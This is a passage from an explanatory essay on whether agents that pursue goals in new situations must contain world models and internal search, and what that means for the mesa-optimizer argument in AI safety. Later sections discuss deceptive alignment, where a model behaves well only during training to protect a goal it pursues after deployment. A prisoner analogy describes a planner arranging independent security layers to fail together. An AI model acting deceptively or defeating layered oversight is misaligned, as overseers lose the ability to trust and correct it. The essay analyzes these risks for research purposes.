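The clause about attention deals with a cleverer counterexample. A very short program can print every possible table for the grid robot. With 24 entries and four possible moves for each, there are 2⁴⁸ tables, or about 281 trillion. Only about one in 505,000 takes the robot to the corner from every square, and nobody planned those that do. Someone who wants a working table therefore has to pick it out, for example by testing tables until one succeeds. According to the conjecture, the agent-like architecture is in this selection process. Chance would occasionally produce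 a working table without selection, so the conjecture can at best hold with high probability.

Garrabrant saw that the conjecture could easily become trivial, since one could define agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. He also saw a possible conflict with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always tell from another program's code whether that program has a given nontrivial behavior. If agent-like behavior and agent-like architecture always occurred together, a program that could recognize the architecture from code could also recognize the behavior, which the theorem rules out. Garrabrant hoped that a probabilistic version that also took a program's history into account might avoid the conflict.

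However, the clause about history may make the conjecture true of every trained network, whether or not the network searches. Gradient descent shapes every trained network, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer. If it also counts as agent-like architecture, it satisfies the clause. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, which would cover a wasp that always responds to the same stimulus with the same routine. But anyone who wants to know what is inside a network needs a version of the conjecture that doesn't rely on the network's history.

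### Attempts at a theorem

Wentworth (2022) set out such a version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Another researcher had offered a $5,000 prize for it. The goal is to show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process.

Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for reaching it. This part has to be separable, so that the rest of the system interacts with it only through the goal that goes in and the plan that comes out. It doesn't have to list possible actions and evaluate each one, which he calls brute-force search. The search robot on the grid has such a part, because its owner can mark any square as the goal. A program that can search for only one fixed goal would satisfy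 Hubinger and colleagues' definition but not Wentworth's.

Wentworth gives no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. He accepts a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but requires a disproof to rule out all such frameworks.

In the comments, Flint looked for counterexamples. He imagined setting his computer to wait 24 hours and then take over many others through an unknown software flaw. The computer would steer distant machines into a particular state without a world model or a plan. Another commenter replied that this isn't robust, because it stops working once someone patches the flaw, whereas a system that could plan would look for other flaws. Whether the example is a counterexample therefore depends on the word "robustly", which the prize announcement had left out of the premise and Wentworth later added.

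Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sketched what a theorem might look like. Each policy runs in every environment of a varied class. One then discards the policies that perform badly and those with long descriptions, since a length limit excludes large tables. The hope is to find a function f for which every remaining policy π satisfies

structure(π) ≥ f(description length, running time, shortfall from ideal performance)

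Here structure(π) measures how agent-like the policy is inside, and equals 1 for an ideal agent. Ideally, f would approach 1 as policies run for longer, the permitted shortfall shrinks, and the length limit falls towards the length of an agent. The limit can't fall much further, because very short programs can't perform well. The environments also have to be varied, since otherwise the wall follower's rule would be enough to perform well.

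Nobody has proved that pursuing a goal in new situations requires internal search. Altair says the claim isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its terms, including the degree of agent structure, have no definition. He also allows that the opposite might be true, and that a whole class of policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* proves that a sufficiently short program with enough correct answers is not a lookup table. Harwood calls this a "very weak" selection theorem. A selection theorem is a result about what structure one gets by selecting for a behavior.

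### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems stronger. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If a regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, the title suggests that every successful controller has a world model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, so it always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model, but it can be constant. If a heater is too weak to get a room above 15°C and the target is 20°C, the best regulator always leaves the heater on. This regulator qualifies as a "model" of the room, although it contains no information about the room.

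Wentworth includes the good regulator theorem among the results that get "zero credit", because it concerns only behavior. *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a more recent version, Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* from January 2025. Any version that only specifies which outputs must go with which inputs doesn't settle whether internal search is required.

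### Recovering causes from decisions

Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result for agents that cope with changes in their surroundings. Let σ be a change, U the agent's utility, π_σ its policy after the change and π\*_σ the best possible policy. The agent satisfies a regret bound if

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π\*_σ] − δ

for every σ in a large set. Regret is how much the agent loses by not acting optimally, and δ is the most it may lose.

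The agent's choices then reveal how its surroundings work. Suppose an agent earns £1 for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on. An experimenter announces that she will turn the lamp off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If the lamp is normally on with probability p, it is on after this step with probability (1 − q)p, so as q rises, an ideal agent guesses "on" until this probability falls to one half. If the agent changes its guess at q = 3/8, p must be 0.8. She then holds down a button and repeats the procedure. If the agent now changes its guess at q = 4/9, the lamp is normally on with probability 0.9 when the button is down. She has learned from the agent's guesses alone that the button affects the lamp.

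Richens and Everitt prove that this works in almost all environments, for every variable that influences the agent's utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be undetectable. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment and with random mixtures of these changes, though it knows which change has occurred. Its decisions also can't affect the environment, so the theorem covers guessing about a lamp but not driving a robot. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this last condition. Judging by its title, a follow-up paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) does so.

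### Recovering a world model from choices between goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that act on their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

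The agent receives goals such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step". A goal can include alternatives, and its depth is the number of steps it has. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If δ = 0.9, the agent needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

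To see how the recovery works, suppose one square of the grid is icy, and a move to the right from it works 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure offers the robot two alternatives:

- Make the first move up, then try the icy move ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Make the first move right, then try the icy move ten times and succeed more than k times.

The robot can't influence its luck on the ice, so it should choose the more likely alternative. If k is 6, "at most six" has a 35% chance, and an ideal robot starts by moving right. If k is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, and the robot starts by moving up. The experimenter divides 7 by 10 and estimates the probability as 0.7, without waiting for the robot to reach the ice. The estimate is exact only because the true probability, 0.7, is a multiple of one tenth.

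A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. It might then switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. In general, if p is the true probability, p̂ the estimate and N the number of attempts, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

N attempts correspond to a goal of depth 2N + 1. For the icy square, the largest possible errors are:

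| Attempts | Depth of the goal | Error if δ = 0 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.046 |

So even an agent that usually fails must reflect the transition probabilities accurately if it meets the bound for goals that are long enough. For rare events, the error can still be large compared with the probability itself, so an agent can meet the bound without knowing much about them.

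An agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a world model. For each goal, it has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can't be used to derive any limit on the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses optimally.

They tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell to 0.031 for the agents with the most training data. For the agents with the least data, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 as the goals got deeper, probably because these agents had learned a poor model. But all the agents were planners that learned a model from random exploration and then used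 it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that someone has built in, but doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

### Random choices and partial information

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always knows the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. In the version for random policies, δ must be less than one half, because at one half a robot could qualify by tossing a coin. Exactly one of the two alternatives on the ice will match what happens, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them succeeds half the time, whatever the value of k. That is at least half the best possible success rate, but the robot's choice carries no information about the ice.

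Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent has to handle. Goals of a given depth can offer any number of alternatives, but his proof needs only two. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the depth, compared with 1/√n in the original theorem. The result is still about what someone can recover from an agent's choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also looks for selection theorems, but for robust decisions under uncertainty.

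### Is a recoverable model represented inside?

Richens and colleagues' title says that general agents "contain" world models. Their proof applies to any policy that meets the bound, regardless of how the agent works, including an enormous table with an entry for every combination of history and goal. The number 0.7 appears nowhere in this table, so someone has to find it by looking up the entries for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and noticing where they change from "right" to "up".

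The theorem shows that information about the environment got into the policy somehow. Older theorems that interpret a person's choices as the product of beliefs and desires don't support this conclusion because, as Richens and colleagues note, one can assign beliefs and desires even to a policy that chooses completely at random. Their procedure recovers how the environment works, and an agent can't match the environment so closely by accident.

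They also argue that a network's activations must encode the world model, because the activations determine what the network does. This doesn't seem to follow. During one forward pass, the activations need only contain the answer to one question, such as whether to start by moving up when k is 6. The experimenter infers the world model by comparing the answers to many questions, and the network might never combine those answers.

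Flint described a planner that would also be hard to classify. It repeatedly samples possible models of the world and adjusts its plan a little to suit each one, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. It should end up with the same plan as a system that first works out what the world is like, but it never stores an overall picture of the world. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of such an algorithm has to keep its world model separate from its planning. Without such a proof, we have to examine a network's internals to find out whether it represents its world.

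### Does a world model imply search?

Suppose the robot does store the number 7 for the icy square. When it gets a choice of this kind, it compares k with 7 and starts by moving up if k is at least 7. It then follows a table to the ice. The robot represents a fact about its world and uses it to make the best choice, but it doesn't predict what would happen under each alternative. It works like the simple thermostat, which compares the temperature with a set point.

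Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning.

The number of possible goals gives a better argument for search. Ten attempts on the ice can produce 1,024 different sequences of success and failure, and a goal could accept any combination of them. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ goals about a single move, far too many to store an answer to each. An agent of limited size that handles all of them must work out its answers. An obvious way is to calculate the probability of each alternative and choose the highest, which would be search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

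But nobody has proved that internal search is the only way, and the recovery theorem doesn't require such a versatile agent. The original proof uses only about as many goals for each transition as there are attempts. Cifuentes showed that goals with two alternatives are enough, which extends the theorem to less capable agents that have less need to search.

### Ways to succeed without search

Feedback is the simplest alternative to internal search. If someone drops a sugar cube into a pool of water, *E. coli* bacteria swim towards it. A bacterium keeps going for longer while the sugar concentration is rising and turns in a random direction sooner when it is falling. This works in a new pool of any shape, as long as the concentration rises steadily towards the sugar. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that existing models of *E. coli* are simple dynamical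 systems, some with feedback loops, and that nobody can derive goals or world models from them. More generally, an agent that can keep checking its surroundings has less need to predict them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended this idea in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model.

Feedback fails when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. A bacterium behind a glass wall would stay near the point closest to the sugar, whereas a planner with a map would go around the wall.

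Combinations of simple rules can also handle new situations. Suppose a game level has 20 places, each with one of ten kinds of obstacle. There are 10²⁰ possible levels, but ten rules are enough if each kind of obstacle always calls for the same response. The CoinRun agents, which coped with new levels while ignoring the coin, might work like this. Success in a huge number of new situations therefore rules out a lookup table but not a set of rules. It is better evidence of search if the parts of the task interact, as in Sokoban, where the safety of a push depends on the positions of the other boxes.

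A system may also learn after its developers deploy it. Flint imagined a computer that sends out simple robots every day and makes more copies of those that collected the most of some resource. The robots get better at working in an unfamiliar place, although none of them has a world model or makes plans. To speed this up, the computer could use video from the robots to train a predictor, and then search for policies that the predictor rates highly. The system would then clearly have a world model and a search process, but because they save time. This suggests that pressure for efficiency may often lead to search, even if nothing strictly requires it.

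The world-model theorems don't rule out this kind of learning. The experimenter on the grid looks only at the robot's first move, before it has experienced the ice. An initially ignorant agent may fail to meet the bound at first and succeed later. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents will have to learn some things while acting where nobody can model the environment in advance. Whether this counts as an exception depends on whether the system includes the computer that selects among the robots, since that computer arguably searches and the individual robots don't.

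### Evidence that would count

One clear counterexample would show that search isn't necessary. It would be a network that is too small to store its answers but still succeeds in new situations where feedback doesn't help, the parts of the task interact, and there is only one attempt. Researchers would also need to understand the network well enough to show that it doesn't compare options. Nobody seems to have found such a case. Researchers have found sets of heuristics in language models and in OthelloGPT, but they haven't tested them in this way.

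Evidence that pursuing a goal in new situations requires internal search would include agents that fail in new situations, but not familiar ones, when researchers disable their comparison of options. It would also include agents that need more computation for harder new problems. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent fits part of this pattern because it benefits from extra computation. But results from one agent in one game don't establish that other successful agents work the same way.

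Altair's proposal suggests a more systematic experiment. Researchers could train networks of many sizes on the same varied tasks, keep those that succeed on new ones, and examine whether they use internal search. If search became more common as the successful networks got smaller, that would support the idea that search is the most compact way to pursue a goal in many situations. If the smallest successful networks relied on rules like the wall follower's, that would be evidence against the idea, at least for those tasks.

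## What the argument about mesa-optimizers needs

Even if a system can pursue a goal in new situations without internal search, mesa-optimizers may be dangerous for the reasons people have given. That depends on which steps of the argument use search. The argument has five premises:

| Premise | What it requires | Does it require internal search? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training produces a model with an objective of its own. | An objective that helps predict what the model will do | No, but search gives "objective" a more exact meaning |
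| 2. This objective can differ from the training objective. | Training situations in which both objectives favor the same behavior | No |
| 3. The model pursues its objective competently in new situations. | Robust outcomes | Nobody has proved that it does |
| 4. Strong pursuit of the objective leads to extreme or harmful actions. | Harmful actions within the model's reach, and an objective that favors them | No, but searching many plans makes such actions easier to find |
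| 5. A model that understands its training may behave well only during training. | Foresight about how its behavior now affects what happens to it later | Probably something close to search |

Hubinger and colleagues rely on search for more than the first premise. They expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations because it calculates its behavior directly from that objective. They also worry that a model trying to maximize its objective will take extreme actions its programmers didn't intend.

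The premise that the two objectives can differ doesn't depend on search. On AXRP, Hubinger imagined training a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the model might go to the end, go to the arrow or get lost. As with the red doors, this ambiguity arises whether the model plans its route or follows rules of thumb.

Hubinger also argued that continuing to train a model after deployment doesn't remove the problem. The model still has to act in each new situation before training can correct it, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo. In an example he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one model's failure puts other models in unfamiliar situations, where they fail too. These failures could do great harm even if none of the models searches for extreme plans.

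### Whether people are mesa-optimizers

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued that the search-based definition excludes people, although people are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers. Most of what people do, such as walking or talking, isn't explicit optimization. Barnett thought the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives for each action, so most of the work goes into coming up with them. He also doubted that the brain compares even these against an explicit objective. If people can be dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, AI systems can be too.

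Barnett's other example was a simple feed-forward network trained in the game with keys and chests. It could follow a wall until it saw a key and then move towards the key. The network only applies this rule of thumb, though an observer might think it searches for ways to collect more keys. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", in which a system trained for one outcome brings about another so bad that people would rather it had failed completely.

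A commenter replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans, and asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued this point adequately. His examples show that a system can pursue the wrong goal without search, but not that such a system could do as much damage as one that plans.

Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice spends every moment trying to escape. Carol would walk out if she found an open door, but she never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for the other hour. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past all five. But Bob, like Alice, will eventually arrange for all the layers to fail at once.

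The commenter argued that a system can be dangerous even if explicit optimization explains only a small part of what it does. This answers Barnett's claim about people well, since someone who acts mostly on habit can still plan a crime. The example also shows what search adds to the premise about harmful actions. The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that nobody is looking for a way to make the layers fail together. Trial and error could find one without planning, but the guards would probably notice the failed attempts.

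### Separating goals from search

One of Hubinger's co-authors replied to Barnett that he was happy to drop the claim that optimization describes trained agents well. He wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals generally differ from the reward it was trained on, which he considered the main point. The term "malign generalization" doesn't refer to goals, so it leaves out this possible explanation of why a system generalizes badly.

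Someone else in the discussion described three versions of the worry:

- The model generalizes in some arbitrary bad way.
- The model generalizes badly in a way that makes it reasonable to describe it as pursuing a goal, and this goal differs from the training objective.
- The model contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

This person thought readers of the 2019 paper worry about the last version but should worry about the middle one. The choice affects which solutions people try, because a tool that extracts a network's objective may be useless if the network has no explicit objective. The co-author agreed that people should think more about the middle version. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik likewise recommends one of his own posts as a complement to the work he wrote with Hubinger, partly because the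 post puts less emphasis on the mechanism of optimization.

Others kept the search premise. One commenter tentatively thought that all the models he worried about most do some kind of search, at least to the extent that people do. If he is right, researchers might be able to divide a model into parts and deal with its objective separately. The comment *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* argues that the arguments for mesa-optimization use "search" to mean general problem solving, in which a process takes an objective and returns something that scores highly on it. This could include a solver that uses algebra, but not a network that can only follow walls and approach keys.

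### Learned search and learned control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski declined to reserve the word "optimization" for either selection or control. In 2020 he applied the distinction to trained networks, separating "mesa-searchers" from "mesa-controllers", which steer towards a goal without internal search. Mesa-controllers might seem less worrying because they don't plan strategically with a model of the world. A thermostat, for example, won't look for a way around people who try to stop it.

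Demski thought one kind of learned controller might be an exception. Researchers had reported that some networks trained by reinforcement learning kept getting better at a task after training stopped changing their parameters. One explanation is that these networks had learned a learning algorithm, which stored what it learned in their activations. Such a network could adapt to new situations and behave in clever new ways without searching through plans. If it also learned a model of the world, it might understand its own training and try to manipulate it.

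Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the results much less surprising and considered them almost no evidence of search. In the experiments, an agent had to find out which of several slot machines paid best. Any good policy for this problem tries the machines and then sticks with the best one, just as any good policy for Pong responds to where the ball is.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, and a robot doesn't know which is better. It picks one at random, then stays after a win and switches after a loss. It wins 50% of the time on its first pull and 82% on later pulls, although it follows the same two-entry rule throughout. So a network's improvement after training doesn't show that it contains a general learning algorithm, let alone a search.

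Demski accepted much of this. He described a weather predictor that first learns that rain always lasts two days, then has to handle longer spells, and eventually patterns that keep changing. At some point its fixed model of the weather starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, but there is no obvious place to draw the line. He concluded that the experiments provided only a little evidence, but thinking about them made him expect more models with the wrong objectives.

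### Behaving well only during training

Hubinger and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a mesa-optimizer pursues the training objective only as a means to its own ends. Hubinger illustrated this with the model that wants to reach green arrows. If the model realizes that training rewards reaching the end of the maze, and that going to the arrow now will lead training to change its goal, it has reason to go to the end instead. It then keeps its goal and can go to arrows later, once nobody corrects it.

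This reasoning requires an objective that extends beyond the current maze, information about how training changes the model, and the ability to predict how the model's behavior will affect its training. The search robot on the 5×5 grid has none of these, so search is not sufficient for deception. But weighing one arrow now against many later means comparing plans, which comes close to what the search-based definition requires.

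A rule without foresight could produce similar behavior. For example, a model might have learned one habit of going to the end of small mazes and another of going to the arrow in large ones. It would behave well in training on small mazes and badly after deployment in larger ones, but not in order to protect its goal. Someone could distinguish it from the deceptive model by convincingly telling both that the next large maze was part of training. The deceptive model would go to the end, while the model with two habits would still go to the arrow.

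The planning may also happen before the model runs. Demski pointed out that a very small circuit might store something like the results of a search and act exactly as the searching agent would, without searching itself. He thought this would be just as concerning. A stored policy could therefore include deceptive behavior, but we would still have to explain how training stored it. The story in which a model protects its goal explains this only if some process had predicted that good behavior in training would serve that goal later.

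### Restating the risk through robust outcomes

Shah also wrote the comment on *The ground of optimization* that restated the worry about AI in Flint's terms. He reasoned that deep learning needs too much data to train a separate system to human level on every possible task, since each system would have to relearn how the world works. If deep learning produces an AI as general as people, it must therefore create a system that can handle new tasks itself. This argument supports the idea that training might produce a new optimizer, but it doesn't require that optimizer to search.

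In this version, "search" and "mesa-objective" are less natural concepts, which Shah counted as an advantage. His argument gives a reason to expect a generally capable system but leaves its goal open, and people might even be able to redirect it with instructions. Shah thus makes fewer assumptions about mechanism, but he still needs a separate reason to expect the system's goal to be wrong. He also thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the sense of the 2019 paper, though he expected malign generalization to affect them. Barnett wrote his post right after discussing the subject with Shah, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

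Shah said the main thing this approach leaves out is intent. He said he might be able to lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so someone who looked only at his behavior couldn't tell that he was able to. Flint suggested that an AI with the right intentions might be one that achieves the user's goal in many favorable environments but can fail after an unlikely mistake. Both thought this suggestion missed the point of the concept, which is to look inside an AI and understand its goals.

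This omission matters most for deception. During training, a model whose objective is to reach the end of the maze and one that only acts as if it has that objective can converge on the same square after the same disturbances. Flint's definition can describe what each model does after deployment, but it gives no reason before deployment to expect them to behave differently.

One commenter on Flint's post preferred to define optimizers by their computation. As a first attempt, the commenter suggested that an agent is an optimizer if it plans towards a goal using abstractions. This excludes evolution, so the commenter thought the definition probably needed broadening, but preferred one that is "vaguely right" to one that is "precisely wrong". Deception requires foresight, and this kind of planning is closer to foresight than robust outcomes are.

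Filan's demand for a definition that people can check before they run a system also matters most here, because a model that behaves well only during training is likely to pass behavioral tests that it can't distinguish from training. Filan regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, which makes such a check possible at least in principle. But people could know that a program searches and still not know whether it understands its training.

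### Goal misgeneralization as a restatement

Work on goal misgeneralization, including experiments by Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, keeps the parts of the argument that experimenters can observe, namely the model's skills and the goal its behavior fits. The CoinRun agents therefore count as an example whether they planned ahead or followed rules.

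This version doesn't require anyone to find an objective inside the network. It also covers the key-seeking network that Barnett thought the original definition wrongly excluded. But it is much less useful for predicting failures. Researchers had to move the coin to find out that the CoinRun agents generally ignored it. Even from the better description, "go right", we can't predict what an agent would do if it had to go left first to get around a wall. An agent following a rule of thumb might get stuck, whereas one that plans would probably find the detour.

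Knowing the mechanism could help with such predictions, but only if researchers can identify the model's objective, its available options and its beliefs about its surroundings. A behavioral description also doesn't explain why a model would take extreme actions or deceive its trainers. An agent's tendency to run past coins is evidence that goals can go wrong, but it isn't evidence that the agent would resist correction.

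### Recent work with and without the search premise

Some research from 2025 and 2026 tests whether models pursue goals, using methods that don't depend on whether the models search internally. The tests by Everitt and colleagues and by Menon and colleagues, for example, can show that a model fails to pursue its assigned goal, but a deceptive model could score well on both.

Other researchers still treat search as central. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues set out to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is (*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR). Like Bush and colleagues, they studied a network that plays Sokoban. Their network is recurrent and has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small.

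The network often makes its character walk in circles near the start of a level, before pushing any boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues think it learned to do this to gain time for computation. When they showed it the starting position several times before its first move, it solved more levels.

Groups of activations inside the network represent the directions in which the player or a box will move. Learned connections extend a plan square by square and add turns near walls. Where plans conflict, the activations for different directions suppress each other until one dominates. Removing the connections that cause this suppression left the network unable to choose a plan. If a plan runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along the plan, and without them the network does not take the wall into account.

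Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". There is strong evidence that it has options and a way to choose between them. Its objective is the least certain part, because they describe what they found as only "sort of a value function". The network was trained to solve Sokoban levels and appears to plan how to solve them, so it is evidence that training can produce internal search, but not that the resulting objective differs from the one the programmers chose.
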